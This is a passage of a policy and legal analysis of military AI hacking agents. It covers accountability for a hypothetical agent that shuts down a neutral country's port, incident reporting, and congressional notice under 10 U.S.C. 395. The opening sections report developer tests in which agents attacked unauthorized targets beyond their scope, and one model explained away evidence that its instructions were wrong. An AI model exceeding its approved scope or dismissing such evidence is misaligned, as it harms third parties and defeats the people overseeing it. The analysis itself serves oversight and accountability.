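These tests were more permissive than a well-run operation would be. The developers had switched off safeguards and asked the models to hack. Anthropic's instructions put no limits on where to search, and AISI, quoted by Out-Law, said its agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Many of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

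Better instructions seem to help. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and controls from its public product could cut its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the familiar name much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Agents should therefore stay within scope more reliably under an order that lists their targets, with a gateway to enforce the list, than the models did in these tests.

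Other differences make military use more dangerous. An attack agent can't have safeguards that make it refuse to hack, and its commander will want it to be persistent. Documents that Biddle obtained describe ECHOTRIBBLE's agents as "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures", which is roughly the behavior that caused problems with the test agents. Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI afterward, but a hostile or neutral government might not. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its instructions were wrong, which is the most worrying finding for a commander. Military intelligence is often wrong too, and an agent told that a server is hostile might dismiss signs that it runs a seaport.

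The tests don't establish how often an agent would exceed its approved scope. Agents overstepped in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, but the three incidents Anthropic reported in July came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Newer models may behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two later models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is still far too often for a weapon.

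### Who answers for the port

The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagreed with headlines that called OpenAI's agents "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. David Krueger, by contrast, told Biddle that AI systems have been seen to "knowingly attack systems that were not intended targets". Even if he is right, courts cannot convict a model, so they have to look for fault in a person. Five parties contributed to the port's closure.

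| Party | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary | Approved an attack on "servers that support" Kestrel | Nobody had mentioned a port |
| The task force commander | Released the agent | The test summary was clean, but he hadn't read its list of gaps |
| The operator | Dismissed a warning that the server might be shared | It was her fortieth warning of the shift, and the others were false |
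| The tester, a civilian employee | Certified the agent | The test range had no port software |
| The supplier | Delivered the agent | In its own trials, the agent had twice mistaken a shared server for a hostile one |

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine would be very hard to apply to the attack on the port. War crimes can occur only in an armed conflict, and even then a prosecutor would need a subordinate who had committed one. Software can't commit a crime, and the operator was careless at most. Even if the agent counted as a subordinate, the commander could cite the clean test summary as evidence that he had no reason to expect the attack. If he had watched the agent attack a port in rehearsal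 and released it anyway, he could be guilty of a crime himself, and prosecutors wouldn't need the doctrine.

Dereliction of duty is more promising because it covers negligence. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether willfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency". If the unit's procedures told the operator to investigate every warning about a shared server, she was probably derelict. If they told her only to "monitor the agent", she could argue that she did, and that anyone would have doubted the fortieth warning after 39 false ones.

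The case against the commander may be stronger, since reading a list of gaps takes a few minutes and he had no alarms to distract him. But he could be convicted only if someone had given him the duty to read it. The penalty for neglect would also be light, at most three months' confinement unless someone died or was badly hurt.

The military code doesn't normally cover civilians, so a civilian tester would face dismissal at worst. A tester in uniform would have a good defense. The Pentagon's testing rules for autonomous weapons exclude cyber tools, so perhaps nobody had a duty to test the port software. Incompetence is also a defense if the person made an honest effort, as in the military's court-martial manual's example of a recruit who tries hard at rifle training and still fails to qualify.

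The Secretary is also a civilian, and signing a vague order isn't a crime. The President can dismiss the Secretary, and Congress can investigate or impeach, but those are political decisions.

The supplier's liability depends on the contract. The government could claim that the agent was defective, but if the contract asked only for an agent that finds and disables hostile servers with little supervision, the supplier can argue that it delivered what was ordered. Once the government accepts a product, it can usually bring claims only for hidden defects, fraud or very serious mistakes. A rare error in how the agent handles shared servers might count as a hidden defect.

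If the port's owner sued, the supplier might invoke a defense from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. It protects a contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers only the contractor knew of. This supplier did not disclose its trials, so it would probably lose that protection. Because the defense also requires precise specifications, a vague contract would make it easier for the port to recover money from the supplier, though harder for the government. Just Security proposes stronger contract penalties for negligence and recklessness by companies that use AI agents under the August 2026 memorandum.

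Past mistakes suggest administrative punishment is the most likely outcome. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigation found that the crew hadn't known the building was a hospital.

Each party in the port case can blame another. The Secretary trusted the tests, the tester followed the available rules, and the supplier built what the contract described. The best remedy is to assign duties before launch. The order could state who must read the list of test gaps, which warnings pause the agent, and who may dismiss them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would help by requiring the Pentagon to identify the accountable decision-makers and operators to Congress and to keep logs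 good enough for an investigation. The bill covers AI used in cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems.

### Whether the United States answers

A state can be responsible even when none of its officials is guilty. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but governments and courts accept much of their content. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

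The conduct of a state's organs, including its military, is attributable to the state. Under Article 7, this is true even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", as long as it was acting in its official capacity. In the 1929 Caire case, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for officers who killed a French citizen after he refused to give them money, because they had used their military position to do it.

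The port's closure would count as an American act whether or not Article 7 applies. American lawyers could argue that it doesn't apply, because an organ is a person or institution, not an AI agent, and no person disobeyed an order. But if everyone followed orders, then launching the agent was plainly an official act of Cyber Command, and the agent was its equipment.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if Kestrel had planted false instructions that sent the agent to the port. The United States could argue that Kestrel caused the damage, though it might still have to answer for launching an agent that was so easy to fool. If the agent belongs to a private company to which US law gives governmental authority, Article 7 covers actions that exceed the company's instructions. If the company only works under the government's direction, an action that goes well beyond its instructions may not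 be attributable to the United States.

Even if the closure is attributable to the United States, it must also breach an international obligation to be unlawful. Governments such as France and Germany consider that a cyber operation can violate another country's sovereignty even if it doesn't amount to force. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that there wasn't enough state practice to establish a general ban on such operations. The separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, which is difficult to show when the closure was an accident. The neutral country would have a stronger case if the outage caused physical damage, for example by making a crane drop a container, or if the United States was at war and the law of neutrality applied.

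Mistake of fact is a limited defense for a state whose agent exceeds its approved scope. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility list six circumstances that excuse a breach, including consent, self-defense and force majeure, but not mistake. Force majeure covers events outside a state's control that make compliance impossible, but it doesn't protect a state that knowingly took the risk, as a state that launches an agent surely does.

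A mistake matters more when the rule depends on what someone knew. The law of war judges an attack by the information reasonably available at the time, so during an armed conflict, an honest and reasonable mistake about the port's server might mean there was no violation. Only a person's belief counts legally, not the agent's, so investigators would ask what the planners knew and whether they had checked if Kestrel shared its rented servers with anyone.

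If the United States is responsible, it must end the breach and make full reparation. Until it does, the neutral country may take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Governments often pay for mistakes without admitting a breach. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. The United States paid $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The port's owner would probably have to rely on a similar settlement, because federal law bars most damages claims against the US government that arise abroad.

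### Reporting rules in the House and Senate drafts

The Pentagon already requires its personnel to report possible violations of the law of war, but an agent's overrun may not be one. Both chambers' drafts of the defense act for fiscal year 2027 would add reporting of AI incidents. The House's version, in the May draft from the House Armed Services Committee, would create a reporting program for the whole department. An incident would be any event in which an AI system:

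- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails"
- performs much worse than it should in realistic conditions
- could foreseeably have caused significant harm, even if it didn't

Unlike the directive on autonomous weapons, the program has no exclusion for cyber tools. It would apply to AI systems within the Department of Defense, however, so it probably would not cover a company's agent working for the Justice Department.

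The port's closure would count as an incident because it caused harm. It is debatable whether the agent also left its approved guardrails, since a lawyer could argue that the server did "support" Kestrel and that the harm wasn't "unnecessary". If the program counted only breaches of guardrails, a commander could lower the incident count by writing vaguer orders. Counting harm and near misses as well makes this tactic much less effective.

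An official would then decide whether each incident needs a response across the department, within one program or only locally. For department-wide responses, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before using the system again. The draft doesn't require this for the other two. If the official classified the port's closure as a local problem, the agent could be in use again the next day.

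The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The two drafts cover similar events, but the association's summary mentions no duty to fix problems and no protection for people who report them. A repository would still be valuable because it would bring together events that might mean little separately. A mix-up between two servers in a supplier's trials and a few odd warnings on different teams could together reveal the fault before it closed a port.

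Secrecy could weaken either system. The commander of a secret operation may not want to record an overrun in a database that hundreds of people can search. The House draft includes protections for classified reports and would send Congress an unclassified annual summary from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary. Gillibrand's bill has its own definition of an incident, which includes "unauthorized autonomous action" that poses a significant risk and was not previously disclosed to the department.

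### Encouraging reports without excusing recklessness

The House program would emphasize non-punitive reporting. The argument is that the operator may be the only person who knows she dismissed a warning, and if she expects a court-martial, she has a reason to keep quiet. The next team would then use the same agent without knowing about its fault. Similarly, Anthropic reviewed its own incidents under what it calls a "blameless postmortem culture".

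The argument against a blameless review is that a country whose port has closed will want someone held responsible. Commanders might also take more risks if they could avoid punishment by reporting promptly, and the review can protect the senior official who signed a vague order.

The House draft offers less protection than the word "non-punitive" suggests, because it protects someone who reports in good faith only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". Prosecutors could still use the agent's logs to charge an operator who reports, so the protection might not reassure operators much.

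Aviation has better models. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. When a military aircraft crashes, the services often conduct two investigations. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so it can find the cause quickly, and a separate inquiry collects its own evidence for discipline and lawsuits.

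The Pentagon could do the same for AI agents. The operator could tell the safety board that she had stopped reading the warnings, and the board could have every team change its alert settings that week. The separate inquiry would use the logs and the signed order to decide whether anyone, including the commander and the officials who drafted the order, had been derelict. Hiding an overrun or deleting its logs should always be punishable, because an operator can report an honest mistake, and nobody can fix a fault she conceals.

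## Notifying Congress within 48 hours

If an AI agent closes a foreign port by mistake, the Secretary of Defense may have 48 hours to notify Congress. The Secretary's intended target determines whether the deadline applies, and the deadline's date depends on when the operation ended. Both the intended target and the end of the operation are harder to establish when an agent chooses its own targets.

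### What section 395 requires

Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to send the congressional defense committees written notice of any sensitive military cyber operation "no later than 48 hours following such operation". The defense committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and Senate, so the intelligence and foreign affairs committees don't receive the notice. The section doesn't list what a notice must contain. The Secretary writes the notification procedures and must tell the same committees about any change at least 14 days before adopting it.

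An offensive or defensive operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

- the US armed forces carry it out
- they intend it to affect a foreign terrorist organization or a country (including its armed forces and its proxies elsewhere), and the United States either isn't in hostilities with that target or hasn't publicly acknowledged them
- it has a medium or high rating on at least one of five risk factors, or the Secretary considers notice appropriate

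The first condition excludes attacks that companies carry out for the Justice Department, but it shouldn't exclude attacks by an AI agent that Cyber Command launches. If government lawyers defend the agent's legal authority by calling it military equipment, they can hardly deny that the armed forces carried out its attacks.

The second condition uses "hostilities" as the War Powers Resolution does, so cyberattacks on an enemy in an openly acknowledged war need no notice under section 395. Administrations have tended to read the term narrowly, which means more cyberattacks require notice. If the 2011 air campaign in Libya didn't count as hostilities, any risky cyberattack on Libya's air defenses during a similar campaign today would be subject to the 48-hour rule.

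Four of the five risk factors are estimates that planners make before the operation, and an agent can make each of them less reliable.

| Factor rated medium or high | When someone can judge it | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collateral effects | Before | Planners may not know which machines it will attack |
| Intelligence gained or lost | Before | It may expose access that nobody expected it to use |
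| Probability of political retaliation | Before, in the concept of operations | It may enter a country that the assessment didn't cover |
| Probability of unwanted detection | Before | It may enter many more networks than a human team would |
| Actual collateral effects | Afterward | It may leave little evidence of what it did |

The last factor matters most after an agent exceeds its scope. If planners rated every risk low and the agent then cut off a city's water, that harm could make the operation notifiable. But section 395 doesn't specify who must determine that the harm occurred and that the agent caused it.

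The deadline also runs from the end of the operation, not from the discovery of the harm. If an operation ends at noon on Monday and analysts don't link it to a hospital's outage until Friday, the deadline will have passed at noon on Wednesday. The Secretary should still notify Congress on Friday, but section 395 sets no new deadline for late discoveries.

The rule has two exceptions. One is for covert action, which the intelligence committees oversee separately. When lawmakers proposed the rule in 2017, Federal News Network reported that it was unclear how many military cyber activities the rule would still cover given this exception. It probably covers most of them, because a year later Congress added section 394's rule on traditional military activities.

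The other exception covers training exercises, if every country where the organizers intend effects has consented. Suppose Estonia agrees to host an exercise and the agent escapes into a Finnish company's network. The exercise would arguably remain exempt, because nobody intended effects in Finland. The AI developers' tests in 2026 showed that such an escape could realistically happen.

### How the definition changed

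Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee first proposed the rule. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat at the time, told Federal News Network that it drew on lessons from overseeing other sensitive military activities. A similar rule already covered operations to capture or kill particular people. Congress created that rule in 2013 and added a 48-hour deadline in 2016, according to the U.S. Code.

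The U.S. Congress enacted the cyber rule in December 2017 as part of *H. R. 2810*, the defense act for fiscal year 2018, and moved it to section 395 the following August. In December 2019, Congress added the risk factors and removed wording that had applied the rule to defensive operations only if they were outside the Pentagon's own networks.

On January 1, 2021, Congress rewrote the whole definition so that it depends on whom the military means to affect, rather than where an operation's effects would occur. The earlier version had excluded areas where US forces were already fighting. The new test suits cyberspace better because an enemy's server may be in a country that has nothing to do with the conflict, but it also limits the rule to operations meant to affect countries, their proxies and terrorist organizations.

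In December 2021 Congress removed the exemption for Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq from the rule on reporting operations to capture or kill people, so the Pentagon now has to report those operations even in a war zone. Section 395, by contrast, still exempts cyberattacks in an acknowledged conflict. The Congressional Research Service's summary of cyber provisions in the defense act for fiscal year 2026 lists no change to it.

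### Targets outside the rule

Under the 2021 definition, whether a risky operation requires notice to Congress depends heavily on the target group's status. An operation against the fictional group Kestrel requires notice if Kestrel acts as a foreign government's proxy. If Kestrel is an ordinary extortion gang, the operation requires notice only if the State Department has designated the group a terrorist organization, as it did with several Latin American cartels in 2025.

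The Secretary's discretion doesn't close this gap, because it can replace only the risk factors, and the operation must still meet the other two conditions. The Secretary can still tell Congress voluntarily.

The port's closure could fall into the same gap. The third condition covers actual harm to anyone, but the second depends only on the intended target. If Kestrel is an ordinary gang, section 395 requires no notice even though the agent closed a neutral country's port. It also requires no notice if the agent strayed into the port while attacking an enemy in an acknowledged war. Congress may most want to hear about these overruns, because a country that had no quarrel with the United States may respond angrily.

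It can also be unclear whether a gang is a state's proxy, and an agent following the gang from server to server won't settle that. The safest practice is to treat the group as a proxy when in doubt, because an unnecessary notice does little harm.

### When an agent's operation ends

A team that wipes a server in 20 seconds knows when the operation has ended, but an agent might attack one network on Monday, wait a week, and attack another. If both attacks count as one operation, the 48-hour notification period begins only when the agent stops for good.

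The wording of section 395 somewhat supports treating the whole campaign as one operation. The factor on political retaliation refers to "the associated concept of operations", which suggests that each operation has its own. Everything the Secretary approves in one concept of operations would then count as a single operation, however long it lasts.

Other wording suggests smaller units. The stronger argument is that the Secretary must give notice "promptly", and a notice about an attack that happened a month ago isn't prompt. The definition also describes "an action" intended to achieve "a cyber effect", which could mean a single attack, but this argument is fairly weak because federal law normally treats the singular as including the plural.

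The campaign reading is probably the easiest to defend in court, though a court is unlikely ever to hear the question. It is also the worst reading for oversight. The Secretary's procedures may already define what counts as an operation, but they aren't public.

If an agent that nobody can contact deletes itself on an air-gapped network, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to do, Cyber Command may never learn when the operation ended. An agent could also finish its attack and keep its access for another two years. The Secretary could solve both problems by setting an end date in the order and starting the 48-hour period no later than that date.

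### A 30-day example

Suppose the Secretary approves a campaign against a foreign navy's supply system, and the United States is not at war with that country. Cyber Command releases an agent at noon on March 1, 2027. The agent causes its first effect at noon on March 3, finishes with the first network a day later, and stops at noon on March 31. By then it has caused three effects on each of 40 networks.

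At noon on March 10, it also shuts down a server that handles a town's emergency calls. It leaves that network at noon on March 13. The table assumes that every network and every effect is risky enough to need a notice.

| What counts as an operation | Notices | First notice due | Notice of the town's outage due | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign | 1 | April 2 | April 2 | The purpose and overall result, after the agent has finished |
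| Each network | 40 | March 6 | March 15 | Which networks the agent chose, within days |
| Each effect | 120 | March 5 | March 12 | Almost every step, but little about how the steps fit together |

Under the first reading, Congress could receive no notice under section 395 until 32 days after the agent's release and 23 days after the town lost emergency call service. The foreign government might retaliate in that time, and the committees could learn of the American operation from news of the retaliation. But the single notice would be easy to read and would describe the whole campaign.

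Under the second reading, Congress would receive about three notices every two days. Someone following them carefully could see the agent shifting from naval warehouses towards civilian shipping companies while there was still time to object. Under the third, Congress would receive more than four notices a day, and the one reporting the outage might be the 28th of 120 similar documents.

Smaller units can also reduce what Congress learns, because each network or effect would have to meet the risk test separately. If planners rated 34 of the networks low on every factor, the second reading would require only six notices, and the committees might never receive notice of the other 34.

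In an extreme case, splitting a campaign could remove every notice. Suppose the chance of detection is 3 percent on each network, which planners rate as low, and the chances are independent. The chance of detection on at least one of the 40 networks is:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

Section 395 doesn't define "medium", but 70 percent is surely at least medium. The campaign would therefore need a notice even though no single network would. Planners should rate the campaign as a whole before deciding how often to report on it.

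### Other reports to Congress

Section 395 is one of several overlapping duties, and some of the others would reach Congress earlier.

| Report | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive operation (section 395) | A risky operation against a covered target | 48 hours after it ends | Defense committees |
| Cyber weapon (section 396) | Use of a cyber capability that a military department has approved as a weapon | 48 hours after use | Defense committees |
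| Delegation and plans (section 1642 of the 2020 act) | A new delegation to the Secretary, or a concept of operations the Secretary approves under one | 15 days | Armed Services committees |
| Quarterly briefing (sections 394 and 484) | Military cyber operations in the previous quarter | Every quarter | Defense committees |
| Annual report (section 1644 of the 2020 act) | Named operations that caused cyber effects | March 1 | Defense committees |
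| War Powers report | US forces entering hostilities, among other events | 48 hours after they enter | Leaders of both chambers |

Section 396 of the U.S. Code, which covers cyber weapons, has no hostilities test or risk factors and applies regardless of the target. It could therefore require notice of an attack on an ordinary criminal gang when section 395 would not. Both sections have the same exceptions for exercises and covert action.

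This rule is also hard to apply to agents. It is unclear whether an agent that runs for 30 days makes one "use" of a weapon or 120. The rule also covers only capabilities that a military department has approved for use as weapons under international law. If an agent writes a new program during the operation and uses it to wipe a server, no department will have reviewed that program. Lawyers could argue that the agent's approval covers whatever it writes, which would preserve the duty to notify Congress but weaken the legal review.

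The 2019 and 2020 defense acts each have a section 1642. The 2019 section, on cyber campaigns by four named countries, requires notices under section 395 when the Secretary uses the authority it grants. The 2020 section covers delegation. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 15 days to tell the two Armed Services committees about any new authority from the President for military cyber operations that the National Command Authority would otherwise hold. The same deadline applies when the Secretary approves a concept of operations under such an authority.

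The notice about a concept of operations must describe the authorized activities, the military objectives, the countries where the military may act and the Secretary's orders. In the 30-day example, if the Secretary approved the campaign on February 20, this notice would be due by March 7. The Armed Services committees would then know the plan more than three weeks before the latest date for a section 395 notice. They would not know which networks the agent had chosen, and they might learn very little from the plan if the order let the agent choose broadly.

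Delegating approval further down the chain of command could weaken this rule. It covers concepts of operations "approved by the Secretary", so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover those the head of Cyber Command approves. A Secretary who delegates that power should still send the notices.

The rule also bears on whether NSPM-13 is still in force unchanged. If the President secretly amended it to give the Secretary new authority, the Armed Services committees should have learned of the change within 15 days, even though the public didn't. An amendment that took authority away might not trigger the rule.

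The quarterly briefings are the broadest of these reporting duties because section 394 requires the Secretary to cover "any military activities or operations in cyberspace" during the previous quarter. They include operations against criminals and in acknowledged wars. But the briefing on an agent that started in January could come in April or later.

The annual report is more detailed and must identify each named operation's purpose, the countries and organizations it affected, the methods, the teams, the infrastructure, the legal authority and the extra cost. But it excludes operations "for which Congress has otherwise been provided notice". The Pentagon could therefore send a two-sentence notice under section 395 and leave the operation out of the annual report. Congress could fix this by requiring the annual report to include every named operation, or by setting minimum contents for the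 first notice.

The War Powers Resolution requires the President to report within 48 hours when US forces enter hostilities, and to estimate the scope and duration of their involvement. The 48 hours start when the hostilities begin for those forces, which would suit a long-running agent much better than section 395 does. But launching an agent from Maryland probably doesn't bring any forces into hostilities as administrations have understood the term. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that the war powers framework was not designed for drone and missile strikes supported by cyber operations. The framework fits an attack by software alone even less well.

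### What the public knows about compliance

The notices are secret, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish how many it sends. Cyber Command has published a total for its 2025 missions but not how many were sensitive. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has missed a deadline under section 395, but outsiders would probably not hear about it if it had. The section sets no penalty for a late notice.

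The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked President Trump for a copy of NSPM-13 in February 2019 and still hadn't received one by July. Jim Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations, also complained that the administration had failed to brief Congress on how the military was using its new authority, according to Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019).

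That month Langevin sponsored an amendment to force the White House to hand over the document. He could not remember the executive branch ever withholding anything so significant from Congress, according to Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019). The complaint was bipartisan. Mac Thornberry, the committee's senior Republican, said the Obama administration had shared its equivalent rules. He had taken the request to the White House counsel, who agreed to follow that precedent.

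The White House still didn't produce the document, so Congress used the defense act of December 2019 to demand it within 30 days. Members of the committee first saw it in March 2020, more than a month after that deadline, according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020). Langevin said reading it had made him "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". He was still unhappy about the delay of more than 17 months, and wanted success measured by more than the number of operations.

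The dispute was about the rules for approving operations, and it shows why notices of individual operations aren't enough. A committee that learns of an attack but can't read the rules can't tell whether the right official approved it. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon withheld any of those notices. It does suggest that Congress may struggle to get an AI agent's limits and test results, which are at least as sensitive as the rules and much harder to understand.

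The better measures Langevin requested would be even more useful for operations by agents. If the committees learn only that an agent affected 40 networks, they can tell little about whether it stayed within its approved scope. They would learn more if the report also included how many networks the planners expected the agent to affect, how many actions its external limits blocked, and how many effects lasted longer than planned.

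### Notice at release

One remedy is to notify Congress both when the military releases an agent and when the operation ends. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains a model. It would let Cyber Command test the use of contractors to gain and maintain access to foreign networks. The Secretary would have to notify the defense committees within 48 hours of each operation's start and again within 48 hours of its end. The notices would identify the target, the contractor, the government employee or service member who supervised the work, and the operation's duration and status.

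If the bill became law as written, Congress would hear sooner about a contractor quietly entering one network than about a military agent attacking forty networks. This difference is hard to justify, since the attack is more likely to cause harm or provoke retaliation.

In the 30-day example, a release notice would be due at noon on March 3, just as the agent caused its first effect. The committees couldn't veto the operation, but they could ask what would happen if the agent strayed. A Secretary who expects that question has a reason to work out the answer before signing.

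The obvious objection is that notifying Congress this early could cause a leak while the agent is still running. More people would know about the operation, and some of them would be politicians with reasons to oppose it. A leak after the operation may embarrass the government, but a leak during it could let the target find and remove the agent, or study it and turn it against someone else.

This objection is serious, but Congress has dealt with it before. The law on covert action normally requires notice to the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but lets the President limit that notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary cases. A release notice could go only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, also eight people. It could describe the type of target and the worst expected harm without naming the network or the flaw the agent exploits.

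According to a Lawfare review of her book on national security AI, Ashley Deeks wants to go further, with a statute that restricts high-risk systems and requires notice of certain AI decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution does for hostilities. In a March 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, she suggested covert action law as one model for requiring the President to approve high-risk uses.

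Requiring the President's signature would encourage the same careful screening as a covert action finding does, but it would reverse much of the 2018 delegation if it covered every offensive agent. The requirement makes the most sense for agents that copy themselves or that nobody can recall. For an agent with twelve listed targets and a working stop command, a release notice is probably enough.

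### Periodic notices and access to logs

A release notice can't describe what the agent later chooses to do. The Secretary could therefore send Congress a short weekly update, plus a separate notice within 48 hours of learning that the agent has exceeded its scope or caused serious collateral harm.

In the example, the release notice would be due on March 3, the weekly updates on March 8, 15, 22 and 29, and the final notice on April 2. The town's outage would require another notice, due by March 12 if Cyber Command learned of it at once. Congress would hear about the outage as quickly as it would if every effect needed a notice, but would have seven documents to read instead of 120.

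The difference grows with the number of agents. If Cyber Command ran 50 such campaigns a year, reporting every effect would produce 6,000 notices. At 20 minutes each, one staff member on each committee would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read them. Sending six regular notices per campaign would produce 300, which would take 100 hours to read and leave time to investigate the worrying ones.

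Weekly updates have drawbacks. Someone at Cyber Command has to write them, and each one is another document that could leak. If the agent is on an air-gapped network, Cyber Command could report most weeks only that nobody has heard from it. Even from that, the committees would learn how much the Secretary was relying on limits set before launch.

Logs would let Congress check the Pentagon's account, which may be wrong through no fault of the person who wrote it. But an agent that takes 600 actions an hour for 30 days produces 432,000 entries. Few congressional staff could interpret them, and the entries might reveal tools, stolen passwords and intelligence sources.

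The committees shouldn't receive all of this routinely. The Pentagon should keep the complete log and let a few cleared staff members examine it in a secure room after a serious overrun. The staff could also check a random sample of logs from other operations, with help from technical experts who don't work for Cyber Command. An agent designed to erase its own records would need an exception, and the Secretary should have to explain to the committees why the operation justified one.

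The executive branch may object that Congress should not inspect a commander's decisions this closely. That argument is stronger during an operation, when questions from Washington could distract the people running it. Afterward, the committees need a way to check whether the agent followed the order, particularly if nobody was watching when it acted.

The Senate bill would also require the quarterly briefings to describe each combatant command's campaign plans, including specific objectives and targets, and how individual operations contribute to those plans. The committees could then compare what an agent did with what the command had been trying to achieve.

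The Secretary could adopt much of this without waiting for the bill. The procedures under section 395 could define an operation, require a notice at release, and start a new 48-hour period when serious harm is discovered. The Secretary would have to send those changes to the defense committees 14 days before they took effect. The Secretary could also use the procedures to commit to notices about attacks on criminal groups, but a later Secretary could withdraw that commitment with 14 days' warning, so a lasting duty would require amending the statutory definition.
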